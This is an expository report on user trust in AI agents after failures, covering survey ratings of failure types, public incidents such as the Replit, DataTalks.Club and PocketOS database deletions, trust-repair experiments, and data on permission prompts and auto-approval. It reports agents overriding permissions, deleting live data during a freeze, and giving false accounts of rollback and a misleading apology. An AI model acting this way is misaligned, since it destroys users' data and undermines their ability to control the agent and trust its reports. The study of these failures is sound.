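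People's memories are no better as a measure of how often failures happen. Before seeing any examples, the 73 experienced users described a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 gave a specific account that fitted the definition, and those accounts covered 14 of the 23 kinds of failure. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology, yet 81% of the people who later answered questions about it had experienced it. Across the 23 kinds, the number of participants who had experienced a failure wasn't clearly related to the number of Reddit reports or unprompted recollections of it.

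### What experienced users rated worst

Mittal and colleagues ran the survey in July and August 2026. Most participants used agents many times a day, and 45% worked in software engineering. Each participant read definitions and short scenarios for five of the 23 kinds of failure. For each, they rated from 1 to 5 how serious the failure was, how easy it was to notice, and how likely they were to delegate similar tasks afterwards. This produced 365 sets of ratings, with 14 to 17 people rating each kind of failure.

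Bypassing security controls had the highest severity rating, 4.24, where 4 means "very serious". In one scenario, a user let an agent change files only inside one folder. When the agent wanted to edit a file elsewhere, the user told it to propose the change and leave the file alone. The agent agreed, then ran a command to give itself write permission, and overwrote the file.

Exposing private information scored nearly as high, at 4.14. At the low end, participants gave 1.83 to agents that misstated which tools they had, 1.93 to agents that asked for permission needlessly, and 2.35 to agents that stopped too early.

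Bypassing security controls also put people off delegating. Their willingness to hand over similar tasks averaged 2.14, where 2 means "slightly unlikely" and 3 is neutral. It was the one kind of failure that Mittal and colleagues singled out as a significant deterrent, and their model implies an average of about 3.0 for the rest. A typical failure therefore left these users undecided about delegating again, and even the bypassing of security controls left them reluctant rather than adamant. (An average near the middle could still include some people who would quit and others who wouldn't care.)

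This pattern supports the earlier point that permission matters apart from the quality of the work. An agent that defeats a security control has broken an explicit rule, while one that asks too often has stayed well within its limits. But participants rated needless requests one scenario at a time, and although a single interruption is a minor nuisance, a hundred a day might be a serious burden.

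Most participants had never experienced the failures they rated worst. Only 5 of the 17 people who rated security bypassing had experienced it, and only 1 of the 14 who rated information exposure had. People generally rated a failure as more serious if they hadn't experienced it, so inexperience might explain these high ratings.

It can account for only a small part of them. Lacking experience raised severity ratings by about 0.7 points on average. For security bypassing, 71% of raters lacked experience, compared with 48% for the other kinds. The extra inexperience would add

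(0.71 − 0.48) × 0.7 ≈ 0.16 points

to its severity, but the actual gap was 1.18. The same sum for willingness to delegate explains about 0.2 of a gap of 0.90.

A bigger worry is that differences between kinds of failure may partly reflect differences between the scenarios. GPT-5.1 wrote three scenarios for each kind of failure, based on real reports, and each participant saw one of the three, so only about five people read each scenario. The stakes also varied. In a scenario about acting without confirmation, an agent published unreviewed code to a hobby project, and the user remarked that it wasn't catastrophic. In one about departing from an agreed plan, an agent wiped a live database.

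### Severity and noticeability

Participants tended to expect more serious failures to be harder to notice. Across the 23 kinds of failure, average severity and average noticeability had a rank correlation of −0.61, where −1 would mean that the two rankings were exact opposites. Those rated both serious and hard to notice included bypassing security controls, failing to ask before a consequential step, and reporting actions the agent never took.

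Hidden failures may well do more harm because they have time to spread. If the student's agent says it has updated her whole project but has missed one file, she may build a week's work on the mistake. People may also be more alarmed when an agent oversteps out of sight. Mittal and colleagues argue that a failure's severity depends on how little the user can see rather than on how much the agent does.

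The ratings can't establish that much, because the same people judged both qualities, often for failures they had only imagined, and nobody measured how long real failures stayed hidden or what damage they did. The question about experience also misses failures that people never noticed, such as an agent bypassing a security control without its user's knowledge. The 5 in 17 is therefore probably an underestimate, and failures that people report having experienced will look easier to notice than failures in general.

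Noticing a failure is also only part of dealing with it. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, studied 695 incidents from two public databases and considered what the people affected could see, stop and undo. These can come apart:

- A user asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general computer work, to tidy a desktop and couldn't *see* which files it was removing. A folder with about 15 years of family photographs disappeared.
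- A user saw an OpenClaw agent deleting a Gmail inbox in bulk but couldn't *stop* it, despite repeated commands.
- A user asked Google's coding agent Antigravity to clear one project's temporary files, and it deleted an entire drive partition. The command skipped the recycle bin, so the user could hardly *undo* any of it.

The person watching the inbox disappear easily noticed the failure, but it was still serious. Wang and colleagues argue that what users can see, stop and undo depends on how much the agent does before involving the user again, as well as on the underlying model. An agent using the same model could fail differently on the same task if it asked the user for approval before each deletion instead of reporting at the end.

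In 261 of the 695 incidents, the system went beyond what the user thought they had delegated. This broad category includes an image tool that lightened an Asian student's skin when she asked for a more professional headshot. The databases hold only incidents that attracted public attention, so they can't show how common such failures are. They also record harm but not what users did in the following months, so they can't show whether people stopped delegating.

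### Why people mind less after living through a failure

Participants who had experienced a kind of failure rated it 0.60 points less serious than those who hadn't but found it plausible, and were 0.87 points more willing to delegate similar tasks again. The gaps were larger, at 0.84 and 0.98 points, compared with people who thought the failure would never happen in their work.

The two groups answered different questions, so this difference doesn't necessarily mean that failures make people more tolerant of agents. Participants with experience described their own most recent episode and rated that. The others had just read a vivid scenario and rated how serious the failure would be if it happened to them. One person might be thinking of an agent that edited one extra file, and another of a wiped database. The groups' ratings could differ by this much even if experience had no effect on anyone's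 attitude.

Experience may still have a real effect, because people who have found a remedy that works have reason to worry less. One participant, whose agent had changed more than it was supposed to, reviewed all the changes, discarded them and redid the fix by hand. Afterwards the participant gave narrower instructions and checked changes before accepting them. Despite the repeated work, this person rated the failure only slightly serious and was somewhat likely to delegate again. In the survey as a whole, people who had experienced a failure more often proposed better instructions or more checking, while those who had only imagined it leaned towards restricting what the agent could do.

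Mittal and colleagues relate their result to the description-experience gap, the finding that people give a risk more weight when they read about it than when they learn about it from experience. Rare outcomes help explain this gap. Suppose one in 20 cases of an agent exceeding its task does lasting damage. Someone who has been through five such cases has a 77% chance of having seen no lasting damage (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77), so she may well consider the problem a nuisance, while someone who reads about a case that did lasting damage will consider it a disaster.

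This gap fits the survey only loosely, though. Research on it typically has people choose between gambles, and compares those who read the odds with those who learn them by trying. The survey's scenarios gave no odds, and the participants with experience had also read the scenarios.

People who quit are a harder problem because the survey would miss them altogether. Suppose 100 daily users suffer the same failure. Thirty would rate their willingness to delegate at 1 and give up on agents, while the other 70 would rate it at 4 and carry on. The true average is 3.1, but a survey of current users would include only the 70 and find an average of 4.0. If people who have never had the failure correctly predict the average of 3.1, the survey will show a gap of 0.9, about the size of the one actually observed, even though nobody has become more tolerant.

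Quitting probably explains only part of the gap. Thirty in 100 would be a lot of people to give up on agents after one failure. Someone who stopped letting an agent near live data but still used it to write code would have stayed in the sample, and her low rating for "similar tasks" would have counted. But Mittal and colleagues deliberately chose frequent users, so people who had quit after a failure were the least likely to take part.

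Coping has the most direct support because participants described what they had changed, but the survey can't show how much of the gap coping explains. A better study would follow people from their first week with an agent, including those who stop using it, and record each failure as it happens. All participants would also rate the same failure scenario, whether or not they had experienced that failure.

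### The Replit deletion

Stated willingness also may not match what people later do. One user's behaviour after a severe failure is unusually well documented because he wrote publicly before, during and after it.

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, which runs an online community and events for people starting software businesses. In July 2025 he was building an app for it with the coding agent of Replit, a software development platform. He first blogged about the experience on 12 July, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). "Vibe coding" means describing the software you want in ordinary language and having an AI write the code.

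The agent had shown warning signs before the deletion. Lemkin complained on 17 July that it had been "lying and being deceptive all day", according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. Yet Tom's Hardware reports that he was still positive about Replit at the end of that eighth day, because he liked its writing and how it responded to ideas.

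On the ninth day he discovered that the agent had wiped the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. He had declared a freeze on all changes and, by SaaStr's count, warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. SaaStr says the agent ran destructive commands after some database queries came back empty. The commands reached live data because the app used one database for both development and real use, which SaaStr hadn't realised.

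Lemkin asked the agent whether it had deleted the entire database without permission during a freeze. It confirmed that it had and listed the instructions it had broken. SFist (2025) reports that the agent also said it had "panicked". A language model produced that explanation after the fact, in reply to an angry user, so it is poor evidence of what caused the deletion and even weaker evidence that the agent felt fear.

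The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that he couldn't roll back the change. SaaStr recovered the data, and The Stack points out that Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback feature that covered database changes. Lemkin also accused the agent of fabricating reports and user data. When he had it write an apology and send it to Replit's staff, he found that the letter was full of half-truths and left out the worst facts.

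Most of these details come from Lemkin or from the agent's own unreliable answers. If they are right, the failures mainly concerned authorisation and honest reporting. The false claim about rollback most resembles misstating the available tools, which Mittal and colleagues' participants rated among the mildest failures, at 1.83. In the scenario they rated, an assistant said it could not create calendar events and then created one. In Lemkin's case, SaaStr nearly gave up on data it could recover because of the same kind of mistake. A category's average rating can therefore be a poor guide to how serious a particular case is.

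Within 72 hours, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the platform would separate development databases from live ones and keep the agent out of the live ones by default. He also promised one-click restoration, a planning mode in which the agent could not change anything, and access for the agent to Replit's documentation. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

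After the deletion, Lemkin asked on X how anyone could use such a tool for real work. On 22 July, four days after the deletion, he posted that he had started using Replit again. In an article about Replit's changes, SaaStr advised other companies to limit such tools to prototypes and non-critical applications. But in a review of its own first 125 days of vibe coding, SaaStr reported more than ten apps in live use, with over 750,000 uses in total. By 2026, it was describing itself as a business of three people and more than 21 AI agents.

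If someone had asked Lemkin on the day of the deletion whether he would delegate again, his answer might have been very misleading. But his situation was unusual. He had put more than 100 hours into the app, he got the data back, and Replit removed the main technical cause within days. His post about the deletion drew almost 2.5 million views, an audience few dissatisfied customers can reach. He also developed ties with Replit, where he later presented his work, and its leaders came to SaaStr's 2026 event.

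### Two deletions in 2026

In February 2026, Alexey Grigorev, the founder of DataTalks.Club, was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move another website onto the cloud infrastructure that already ran the club's data and machine learning courses. Grigorev teaches the infrastructure tool involved. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* notes that Claude had advised against sharing the infrastructure. Fortune (2026) traces the accident to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which left the automation unable to distinguish the live system from duplicates that were safe to delete. The agent destroyed the live system, including two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries, and the automatic backups were lost too.

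In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Grigorev mostly blamed himself, writing that he had been "overly reliant" on the agent. Amazon's support staff helped him restore the database in about 24 hours. Rootly later interviewed him for *Hey Claude, where's my database?* about the guardrails he now uses. This suggests he set tighter limits on agents rather than giving up on them, though a person can limit agents on some tasks and stop using them for others.

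The other case involved PocketOS, which makes software for managing rentals. In April 2026, a coding agent in the editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and backups. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports a 30-hour outage. According to Jer Crane of PocketOS, the agent tried to fix a mismatch in login credentials by deleting a storage volume. It used an access token that the team hadn't realised could do that. The deletion took nine seconds, so even someone watching the screen would have had almost no time to intervene.

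The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* reports that the company eventually recovered the data and that everyone there was vibe coding again. It advises caution about the details because some of them came from the chatbot. This is weak evidence of how people behave after a failure, but it is consistent with Lemkin's return to Replit.

All three owners got their data back, and they might have reacted differently to a permanent loss. They also told their stories in public, which someone who quietly cancelled a subscription would have had less reason to do. People who go back to an agent may also give it less authority than before. Lemkin returned to a platform that was changing its defaults to keep the agent away from live data, so he could use it as much as ever while delegating less of the kind of work that had gone wrong.

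## What restores trust after an error

Suppose OpenClaw has sent the professor a wrong date, and the student no longer wants it to write her emails. Several kinds of trust repair are possible. OpenClaw could apologise and give its account of what went wrong. It could get the next twenty emails right, which would give her new evidence of its ability. Or she could change its settings so that it can write drafts but not send them, which would limit the harm its next mistake can do.

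### Apology and denial between people

In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004), 200 business students played a manager hiring a senior tax accountant. They watched a filmed interview in which the recruiter told the applicant that references from her last job had accused her of understating a client's capital gains on a tax return. In one version she had not known the tax rules (a failure of ability), and in the other she had understated the gains on purpose (a failure of integrity). The applicant then either apologised, took the blame and said it wouldn't happen again, or denied the accusation and blamed office politics.

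A separate pilot with 71 students measured trust just before and just after the accusation. These are the average ratings, out of 7, for willingness to hire her:

| Accusation | Before the accusation | After the accusation | After an apology | After a denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She didn't know the rules | 5.28 | 3.26 | 4.56 | 4.22 |
| She did it on purpose | 4.84 | 2.00 | 3.57 | 4.45 |

An apology restored slightly more trust than a denial after the failure of ability, and a denial restored clearly more after the failure of integrity, but neither restored it fully. Judging by the pilot, the apology recovered about 64% of the lost trust after the failure of ability, and the denial about 86% after the failure of integrity. Some of that recovery may have had little to do with what the applicant said, because the pilot stopped the film right after the accusation and no group in the main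 experiment saw the applicant say nothing.

Ratings of the applicant's competence were almost the same whether she apologised for not knowing the rules (4.56) or denied it (4.46). Ratings of her integrity were about a point higher when she apologised (5.32) than when she denied it (4.27). If this holds for software, an agent that apologises for a wrong date might seem more honest without persuading anyone that it will get the next date right.

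Kim and colleagues explain the results by how people interpret a single act. If an accountant files one difficult return correctly, people conclude that the accountant is competent, while a bad return may only reflect a bad day. People judge integrity the other way round, because dishonest accountants also file honest returns much of the time, but only a dishonest accountant falsifies one. Admitting a failure of ability therefore does little damage, and the promise to do better helps restore trust. If the accountant admits a failure of integrity, however, people take it as confirmation of dishonesty, and no promise makes up for that. Fuoli and colleagues note that later experiments on trust between people have found the same pattern.

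In a second experiment, 444 students also read an official ruling on whether the applicant was guilty. When she was found guilty of a failure of ability, willingness to hire her averaged 2.85 if she had denied it and 4.21 if she had apologised. For a failure of integrity, the averages were 2.82 and 4.07. Lying about the failure of ability also made her seem much less honest, with an integrity rating of 2.62 against 4.60 for an apology. For the deliberate misfiling, Kim and colleagues point out that lying made little difference on most measures. Guilty applicants scored 2.72 for integrity if they had denied it and 2.63 if they had apologised. But willingness to hire is the measure closest to delegation, and lying lowered it by more than a point for both kinds of failure.

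### How much of this applies to machines

The second experiment resembles an agent's situation more than the first does. An action usually leaves a record, so a student can check her sent folder to see whether the agent sent the email. A false denial would therefore be unlikely to help, even after a failure of integrity.

The explanation also fits machines poorly. It depends on people discounting a single bad performance, but people working with automated aids tend to react more strongly to failures than to successes. They may not dismiss a machine's error as a one-off, particularly if they expect it to repeat its mistakes.

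It is also unclear what users would see as a failure of integrity. In the integrity version of the 2004 experiments, the applicant had cheated on purpose. An agent that sends an email without asking has exceeded its authorisation, but the user may blame a software fault and treat it as a failure of ability. The incorrect tax return was the same throughout the experiments, and changing the explanation for it was enough to reverse which response worked better.

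### Apologies from robots and chatbots

Research on robots usually compares apologies, denials, explanations and promises. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, a 2025 study, scripted several responses for a robot that had delivered to the wrong room. The robot might explain that it had mixed up the room numbers, or say, "I'm sorry for the mistake. I'll make sure it doesn't happen again." A longer explanation blamed a smudge on the camera and added that a staff member had cleaned the lens, which gives the listener a reason to expect better deliveries.

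Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan have run several experiments comparing the four strategies. In one with 164 participants, explanations were the most effective at restoring a robot's perceived integrity, according to the university, and apologies were more effective than denials at restoring both perceived integrity and benevolence. The experiment did not find the advantage for denial after failures of integrity that was so marked in the applicant study. This is weak evidence against that advantage, because the robot was not accused of cheating.

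*Three strikes and you are out!* (2023) tested whether a robot can regain trust after repeated errors. The 240 participants worked with a robot that made three mistakes and followed each with an apology, an explanation, a promise or a denial. None of these fully restored its trustworthiness. Apologies, explanations and promises restored its perceived benevolence about equally well, but not its perceived ability or integrity. Denials were the least effective.

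*When Robots Say No* (2025) raises the fair objection that the robot may have made its next mistake before trust had time to recover. If an apology had restored trust to its original level, that trust would probably have been too high, because someone who has watched a robot fail three times has good evidence that it is unreliable.

Esterwood and Robert's 2025 meta-analysis combined 22 studies of robots, with 3,763 participants in total, that each compared trust repair with no repair. The overall effect was statistically significant but, in Esterwood's words, "so small that it's not practically meaningful" (Hindi, 2025, *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*). Apologies and explanations worked best. The average includes denials, so it can understate the better strategies, but Esterwood and Robert still judged the strategies to have limited success.

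The wording of a repair and its audience may matter more than which of the four repairs is used. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reviews experiments in which apologies that accepted blame worked better than denials, and denials sometimes worked worse than saying nothing. Trust falls more sharply when a robot breaks a promise than when it errs again after a simpler repair. In *Having the Right Attitude*, Esterwood and Robert found with 100 participants that people's attitudes towards robots affected how well repairs worked, promises most of all.

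Researchers have given less attention to the failure that most resembles OpenClaw's unrequested email. In their review, Esterwood and Robert (2022) noted that the field had not explicitly examined violations of benevolence, which might include a robot acting directly against a person's wishes. How people respond to an apology for bringing the wrong parcel is a poor guide to how they would respond to an apology for acting without permission.

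People's reactions to a chatbot's error depend on the kind of error. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) studied bare, empathic and explanatory apologies from chatbots, and coded how people responded to a factual mistake, a biased answer and a hallucination (an invention presented as fact). After the hallucination, about 20% of responses said trust would depend on the AI's future performance, and 17.5% expressed a loss of trust. After the biased answer, only 1.5% made trust conditional in this way, and 40% called the error minor. So when a chatbot apologizes for a serious error, a fair number of people wait to see how it performs before deciding whether to trust it.

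### Recovery through good work

How many successes does it take to make up for one failure? In Yang and colleagues' picture-recognition experiment the answer was about three, but it should depend on how much the person trusted the system beforehand. Guo and Yang's Beta model gives a formula. If a person's trust was p before the failure, and a failure weighs f and a success s, the number of successes needed to return to p is

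n = (f / s) × p / (1 − p)

A student who trusts the agent at 75% and weighs successes and failures equally needs to see three successes to regain that trust after one failure. At 90% she needs nine, and at 99% she needs 99. If failures weigh two and a half times as much as successes, as in Guo and Yang's illustrative values, she needs about 8, 23 and 248. At one email to the professor a week, a student who started at 90% would need about two months to recover with equal weights, and more than five months if failures weigh more.

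Trust returns to its former level only if the agent succeeds enough times before its next failure. An agent that is right 90% of the time averages nine successes per failure, which is just enough for a user who needs nine to regain trust but far too few for one who needs 23.

The formula assumes that the agent stays the same, but people may respond differently if they can see that it has improved. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) contrasts two findings from research on robots. Words alone did not fully restore trustworthiness after repeated failures, but trust rose above its initial level when robots showed that they had improved. This makes sense if people distrust machines partly because they expect them to repeat their errors. Visible improvement addresses that concern directly, while a run of successes only makes another failure seem less likely.

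Trust can also recover fully without any announced change. This happened among the drivers in Ebinger and colleagues' simulator, though they had to stay in the car and watch the system work.

Good work may repair a failure of integrity more slowly. If OpenClaw once sent an email without asking, asking the next ten times will only partly reassure its user, since an agent that usually asks could still fail to ask the eleventh time. Kim and colleagues' reasoning about honest behaviour applies here even if people don't think the agent has a character.

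### Being able to adjust an imperfect algorithm

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, whose 2015 studies made algorithm aversion well known, later looked for a way to reduce it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, they asked people to forecast how real high school students had ranked on a maths test, and paid them more for accurate forecasts. A statistical model also made forecasts, which participants knew in advance were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

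In the first experiment, with 288 participants, some had to choose between using the model's 20 forecasts unchanged and using only their own. Just 32% chose the model. When participants could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, and when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts, 73% did. In a second experiment, with the airline task and 1,040 people, 47% chose the fixed model and 75–77% chose the adjustable ones.

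How much control people had hardly mattered, as long as they had some. In a third experiment, 47% of participants chose the model when they couldn't change its output, compared with 71% when they could adjust it by up to 10 percentiles, 71% for 5 and 68% for 2. Those allowed two percentiles used only 1.33 on average. People seem to have wanted some say in the result. Protection from the model's mistakes can't have been their main reason for choosing it, because such a small adjustment could do little about an average error of 17.5 percentiles.

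In these three experiments, people chose before they had used the model, so the results concern willingness to start using it. The fourth comes closer to testing how trust is repaired. Its 818 participants made ten forecasts by an assigned method and then learned how large the errors had been. Those who had to accept the model's forecasts became less satisfied with the method and less confident in it. Those who could adjust the forecasts showed no significant fall in either, even though their results were no better. For the next round, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the forecasts chose to use the model without adjustment, compared with 12% of those who had been forced to accept them.

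Control therefore seems to have prevented a loss of confidence, and there is some sign that it can also restore confidence. After watching the fixed model err, participants could choose it again, rely on themselves, or use it with adjustments, and they most often chose the adjustable version. But the ratings covered the whole method, including the participant's own contribution, so people who had shaped the forecasts may have been reluctant to criticise their own work.

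The extra control did little to reduce accuracy when Dietvorst and colleagues limited it. In the second round, the average error was 17.9 percentiles for people who adjusted the model by up to 10 percentiles, 18.2 for those who left it alone, 20.3 for those who used it freely and 24.5 for those who ignored it. People chose their own method, so the gaps may partly reflect differences between the people who chose each one.

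### Previews, undo and narrower permissions

We can't tell from the forecasting experiments whether a preview or an undo button would have the same effect for an agent that acts, because people in those experiments could change a forecast before it counted. A preview that lets the student edit an email before it is sent is closely comparable. Undo is less so, because it returns control to her only after the agent has acted, and it may not be available for an email at all.

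An editable preview and an undo button would help for different reasons. If people mainly want a say in the result, a preview should restore more trust than an undo button that prevents just as much harm, but if they mainly worry about damage, the two should do equally well. The forecasting results support the first possibility, as does the reaction of the Virginia Tech students, most of whom thought the email was fine but still wanted to see it first. However, their wanting a preview doesn't show that one would have restored their trust.

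Unlike giving up on the agent, a drafts-only setting also lets the student keep gathering evidence of how well it works. She can read each draft, see how often she has to make corrections, and decide after a couple of months whether to let the agent send routine emails again.

Limits of this kind also suit failures of integrity, which are hard to repair with words or good behaviour. If an agent cannot send email, its users don't have to trust it to ask first. Kim and colleagues suggested studying how organisations can respond, such as with new rules and oversight committees. Replit's separation of development databases from live ones was one such response. Lemkin's return to the platform is consistent with that change having worked, although he had several other reasons to go back.

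### When an AI catches the mistake

Showing that the error was caught may also restore trust. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a human adviser. The 157 participants played students planning a course schedule. For about half, the adviser at first missed that a chosen course was invalid. Then either the adviser found the problem in a rule book, the adviser consulted an AI that found it, or an AI monitoring the conversation flagged it unprompted. Everyone ended up with a valid schedule.

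Participants rated how likely they were to use the adviser again, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Who checked the schedule | No mistake | Mistake, then corrected | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser alone | 6.36 | 4.39 | 1.97 |
| AI, at the adviser's request | 6.10 | 4.89 | 1.21 |
| AI, automatically | 5.93 | 5.32 | 0.61 |

The mistake lowered trust in the adviser on every measure, and the AI's involvement did not significantly reduce that loss. Correcting the mistake did not significantly raise trust in the AI either. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues suggest that a visible correction shows people that the process can recover, but also that the adviser needed correcting.

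Corrective AI may still make a difference. The fall in the last row is less than a third of the fall in the first, and with 22 to 29 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. A Bayesian analysis favoured no effect, but it compared only the two ways of using an AI, so it provides little evidence about whether having one helps. No group saw an uncorrected mistake, so the first row shows the penalty after the adviser corrected the mistake unaided.

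The adviser was also a person, and the AI was always right. A second AI that checks an agent's emails might protect trust in the agent better or worse than this. If it caught the wrong date before the email went out and didn't tell the student, she would have no failure to react to, but she also couldn't know how often the agent needed correcting.

### Trust that the system hasn't earned

Restoring trust helps the user only if the system deserves it. Suppose an error lowers the student's trust in OpenClaw's emails from 80% to 65%, and an apology raises it to 75%. If the agent gets 80% of its emails right, the apology mostly corrects an overreaction. If it gets 60% right, her trust was nearly accurate after the error, and the same apology makes it less accurate.

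Several of the repairs that work don't depend on whether the system has improved. *Apologies Repair Trust via Perceived Trustworthiness and Negative Emotions* notes that between people, even needless apologies such as "I'm sorry about the rain!" can raise trust. *When Robots Say No* describes an experiment by Bai and Chen in which the most effective explanation for a robot's failure blamed outside causes. A designer could script that explanation whether or not it was true. Letting people adjust a model's forecasts by two percentiles made them far more willing to use it. This helped them because the model forecast better than they did, but token control might also make people comfortable with a bad agent.

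Admitting errors can also mislead people. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* cites a study in which people saw agents that corrected their own mistakes as more capable than agents that made none. Someone who relied on that impression would choose the less reliable agent.

Language models make the problem more pressing because they can effortlessly produce a fluent apology for any complaint. Replit's agent wrote a letter of apology to the company's staff, and Lemkin found it full of half-truths. An agent that promises never to repeat a mistake may not retain the conversation in which it made the promise. Esterwood advises that robots should master a task before trying to repair trust, since otherwise they risk losing it for good.

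A repair gives the user useful evidence if it would have been hard to offer without a real change. Suppose an agent misread a student's meeting notes and emailed someone the wrong date. Twenty correct emails would be useful evidence, and so would a block on sending email, which she can check by asking the agent to send something and seeing it fail. An apology would count only if it came with something she could verify, such as the line the agent misread and the correction that now prevents the error. Even a real limit justifies trust only in what it covers, so she still needs to check the dates in the agent's drafts even if it can't send them.

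## How closely people supervise agents, and when checking is worth it

A student who lets OpenClaw write drafts but not send them still has to read every draft, which takes time. Whether the reading is worth it depends on four quantities:

- p, the chance that the action is wrong
- d, the share of wrong actions that the check catches
- L, the loss if a wrong action goes through
- c, the cost of the check

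On average a check prevents a loss of p × d × L, so it pays when

p × d × L > c

Suppose OpenClaw gets 2% of its emails wrong, and a wrong one costs the student 100 minutes of apologies and rearranged meetings. Reading a draft takes her one minute and catches 80% of the errors. Each check then saves her 1.6 minutes on average and costs one, so she should read the drafts. Either of two changes would reverse that:

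| Situation | p | d | L (minutes) | Loss prevented per check | Worth one minute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She reads attentively | 0.02 | 0.8 | 100 | 1.6 minutes | Yes |
| Her attention drifts | 0.02 | 0.3 | 100 | 0.6 minutes | No |
| An undo button limits the harm | 0.02 | 0.8 | 10 | 0.16 minutes | No |

The last two rows need different responses. With an undo button, she can skip the check and lose only 0.2 minutes per email on average. If her attention drifts, she loses two minutes per email without the check and 2.4 with it (1.4 from the errors she misses, plus the minute of reading). The check then wastes time, but letting the agent go ahead without it still isn't safe. She would do better to check only the date and the recipient, or to write the important emails herself.

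Checks that catch more errors also take longer. In this example, a five-second glance (about 0.08 minutes) is worth the time even if it catches only one error in 20, so someone who approves requests quickly isn't necessarily being careless.

The rule uses averages, so it can mislead a user who could not recover from the worst outcome. A small company might sensibly pay for checks that lose money on average if they reduce the risk of losing its only database. The rule also leaves out the value of having a say, which mattered to the Virginia Tech students.

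### When an agent should act, ask or wait

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research described this trade-off from the system's side in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His program LookOut read a user's email in Microsoft Outlook and estimated how likely the user was to want help scheduling a meeting. It then acted, asked or did nothing, depending on that probability and the benefits and drawbacks of each option.

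The same reasoning gives thresholds for OpenClaw. Say that sending a wanted email saves the student five minutes, sending an unwanted one costs her 100, and a question costs her one minute and always gets a reliable answer. If q is the probability that she wants the email sent, the average gains in minutes are

act: 5q − 100(1 − q)

ask: 5q − 1

wait: 0

Asking is better than waiting when q is above 20%, but acting without asking is best only when q is above 99%. The 99% threshold comes from the checking rule, with p = 1 − q and a check that catches every error. If an undo button reduces the time lost to an unwanted email to ten minutes, the threshold for acting falls to 90%.

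All this requires a good estimate of q. An agent that is wrongly sure of what the user wants will not ask when a question would help most. Questions are also less of a burden when they don't interrupt anything, and LookOut tried to wait until the user had probably finished reading the message before offering help.

Most permission prompts are much cruder than this. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks permission before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. A fixed list like this partly reflects the possible loss, but not how likely the user is to object.

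### How supervision changes with experience

Claude Code users can also turn on auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking about each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked its use among people who had signed up after 19 September 2025. New users ran the agent on full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, Blockchain News reports, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet the experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns against 5%. (A turn is one stretch of the agent's work in a session.)

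These two trends are compatible. A user who approves each step can stop a bad one by refusing it, so she seldom needs to interrupt. Once she turns off the approval prompts, interrupting is her main way to stop the agent. She then supervises during the action instead of before it, which may be too late, as with the nine-second deletion at PocketOS.

The comparison also involves different kinds of people. Anyone who signed up after 19 September and reached 750 sessions before the study appeared in February averaged at least about five sessions a day. Such heavy users may have been comfortable with automation from the start, so the figures don't show that individual users doubled their use of auto-approval.

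Anthropic's text, as reposted by The Greek Courier, describes the shift as trust building up steadily. It adds that Claude Code asked about every action by default, so some users may just have been adjusting the product to their taste as they learned it.

People also let the agent work for longer at a stretch. Between late September and early January, the longest one in 1,000 turns went from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. A typical turn lasted about 45 seconds, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki. The rise was smooth even when Anthropic released new models, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Users may have trusted the agent more, or learned to give it bigger jobs.

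Claude Code sometimes stopped to ask for clarification without any rule requiring it to. As tasks became more complex, it did so more often than people interrupted it, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. AI Agent Economy's *Claude Code Auto Mode* puts the ratio at two to one. These questions are closer to what Horvitz had in mind than a prompt before every command, because they can depend on how unclear the request is. But a count of questions doesn't show whether they came at the right moments, since an agent could ask twice about a report's layout and then delete a folder without asking.

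Digital Watch also reports that most actions in the study were low-risk and reversible, and only a tiny fraction were irreversible, such as sending a message to someone outside. So L is small for most steps, and skipping the check is reasonable. But a user who turns off all the prompts also loses the few that matter.

### What a high approval rate can show

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that follows many requests for approval. Anthropic begins its case for it with how rarely people refuse. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026).

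Neither figure shows that people had stopped reading the requests. If 3% of requests were wrong, a perfectly attentive user would still approve 97%. To measure how many errors people catch, someone has to plant known errors among the requests.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated classifier, a second model that reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

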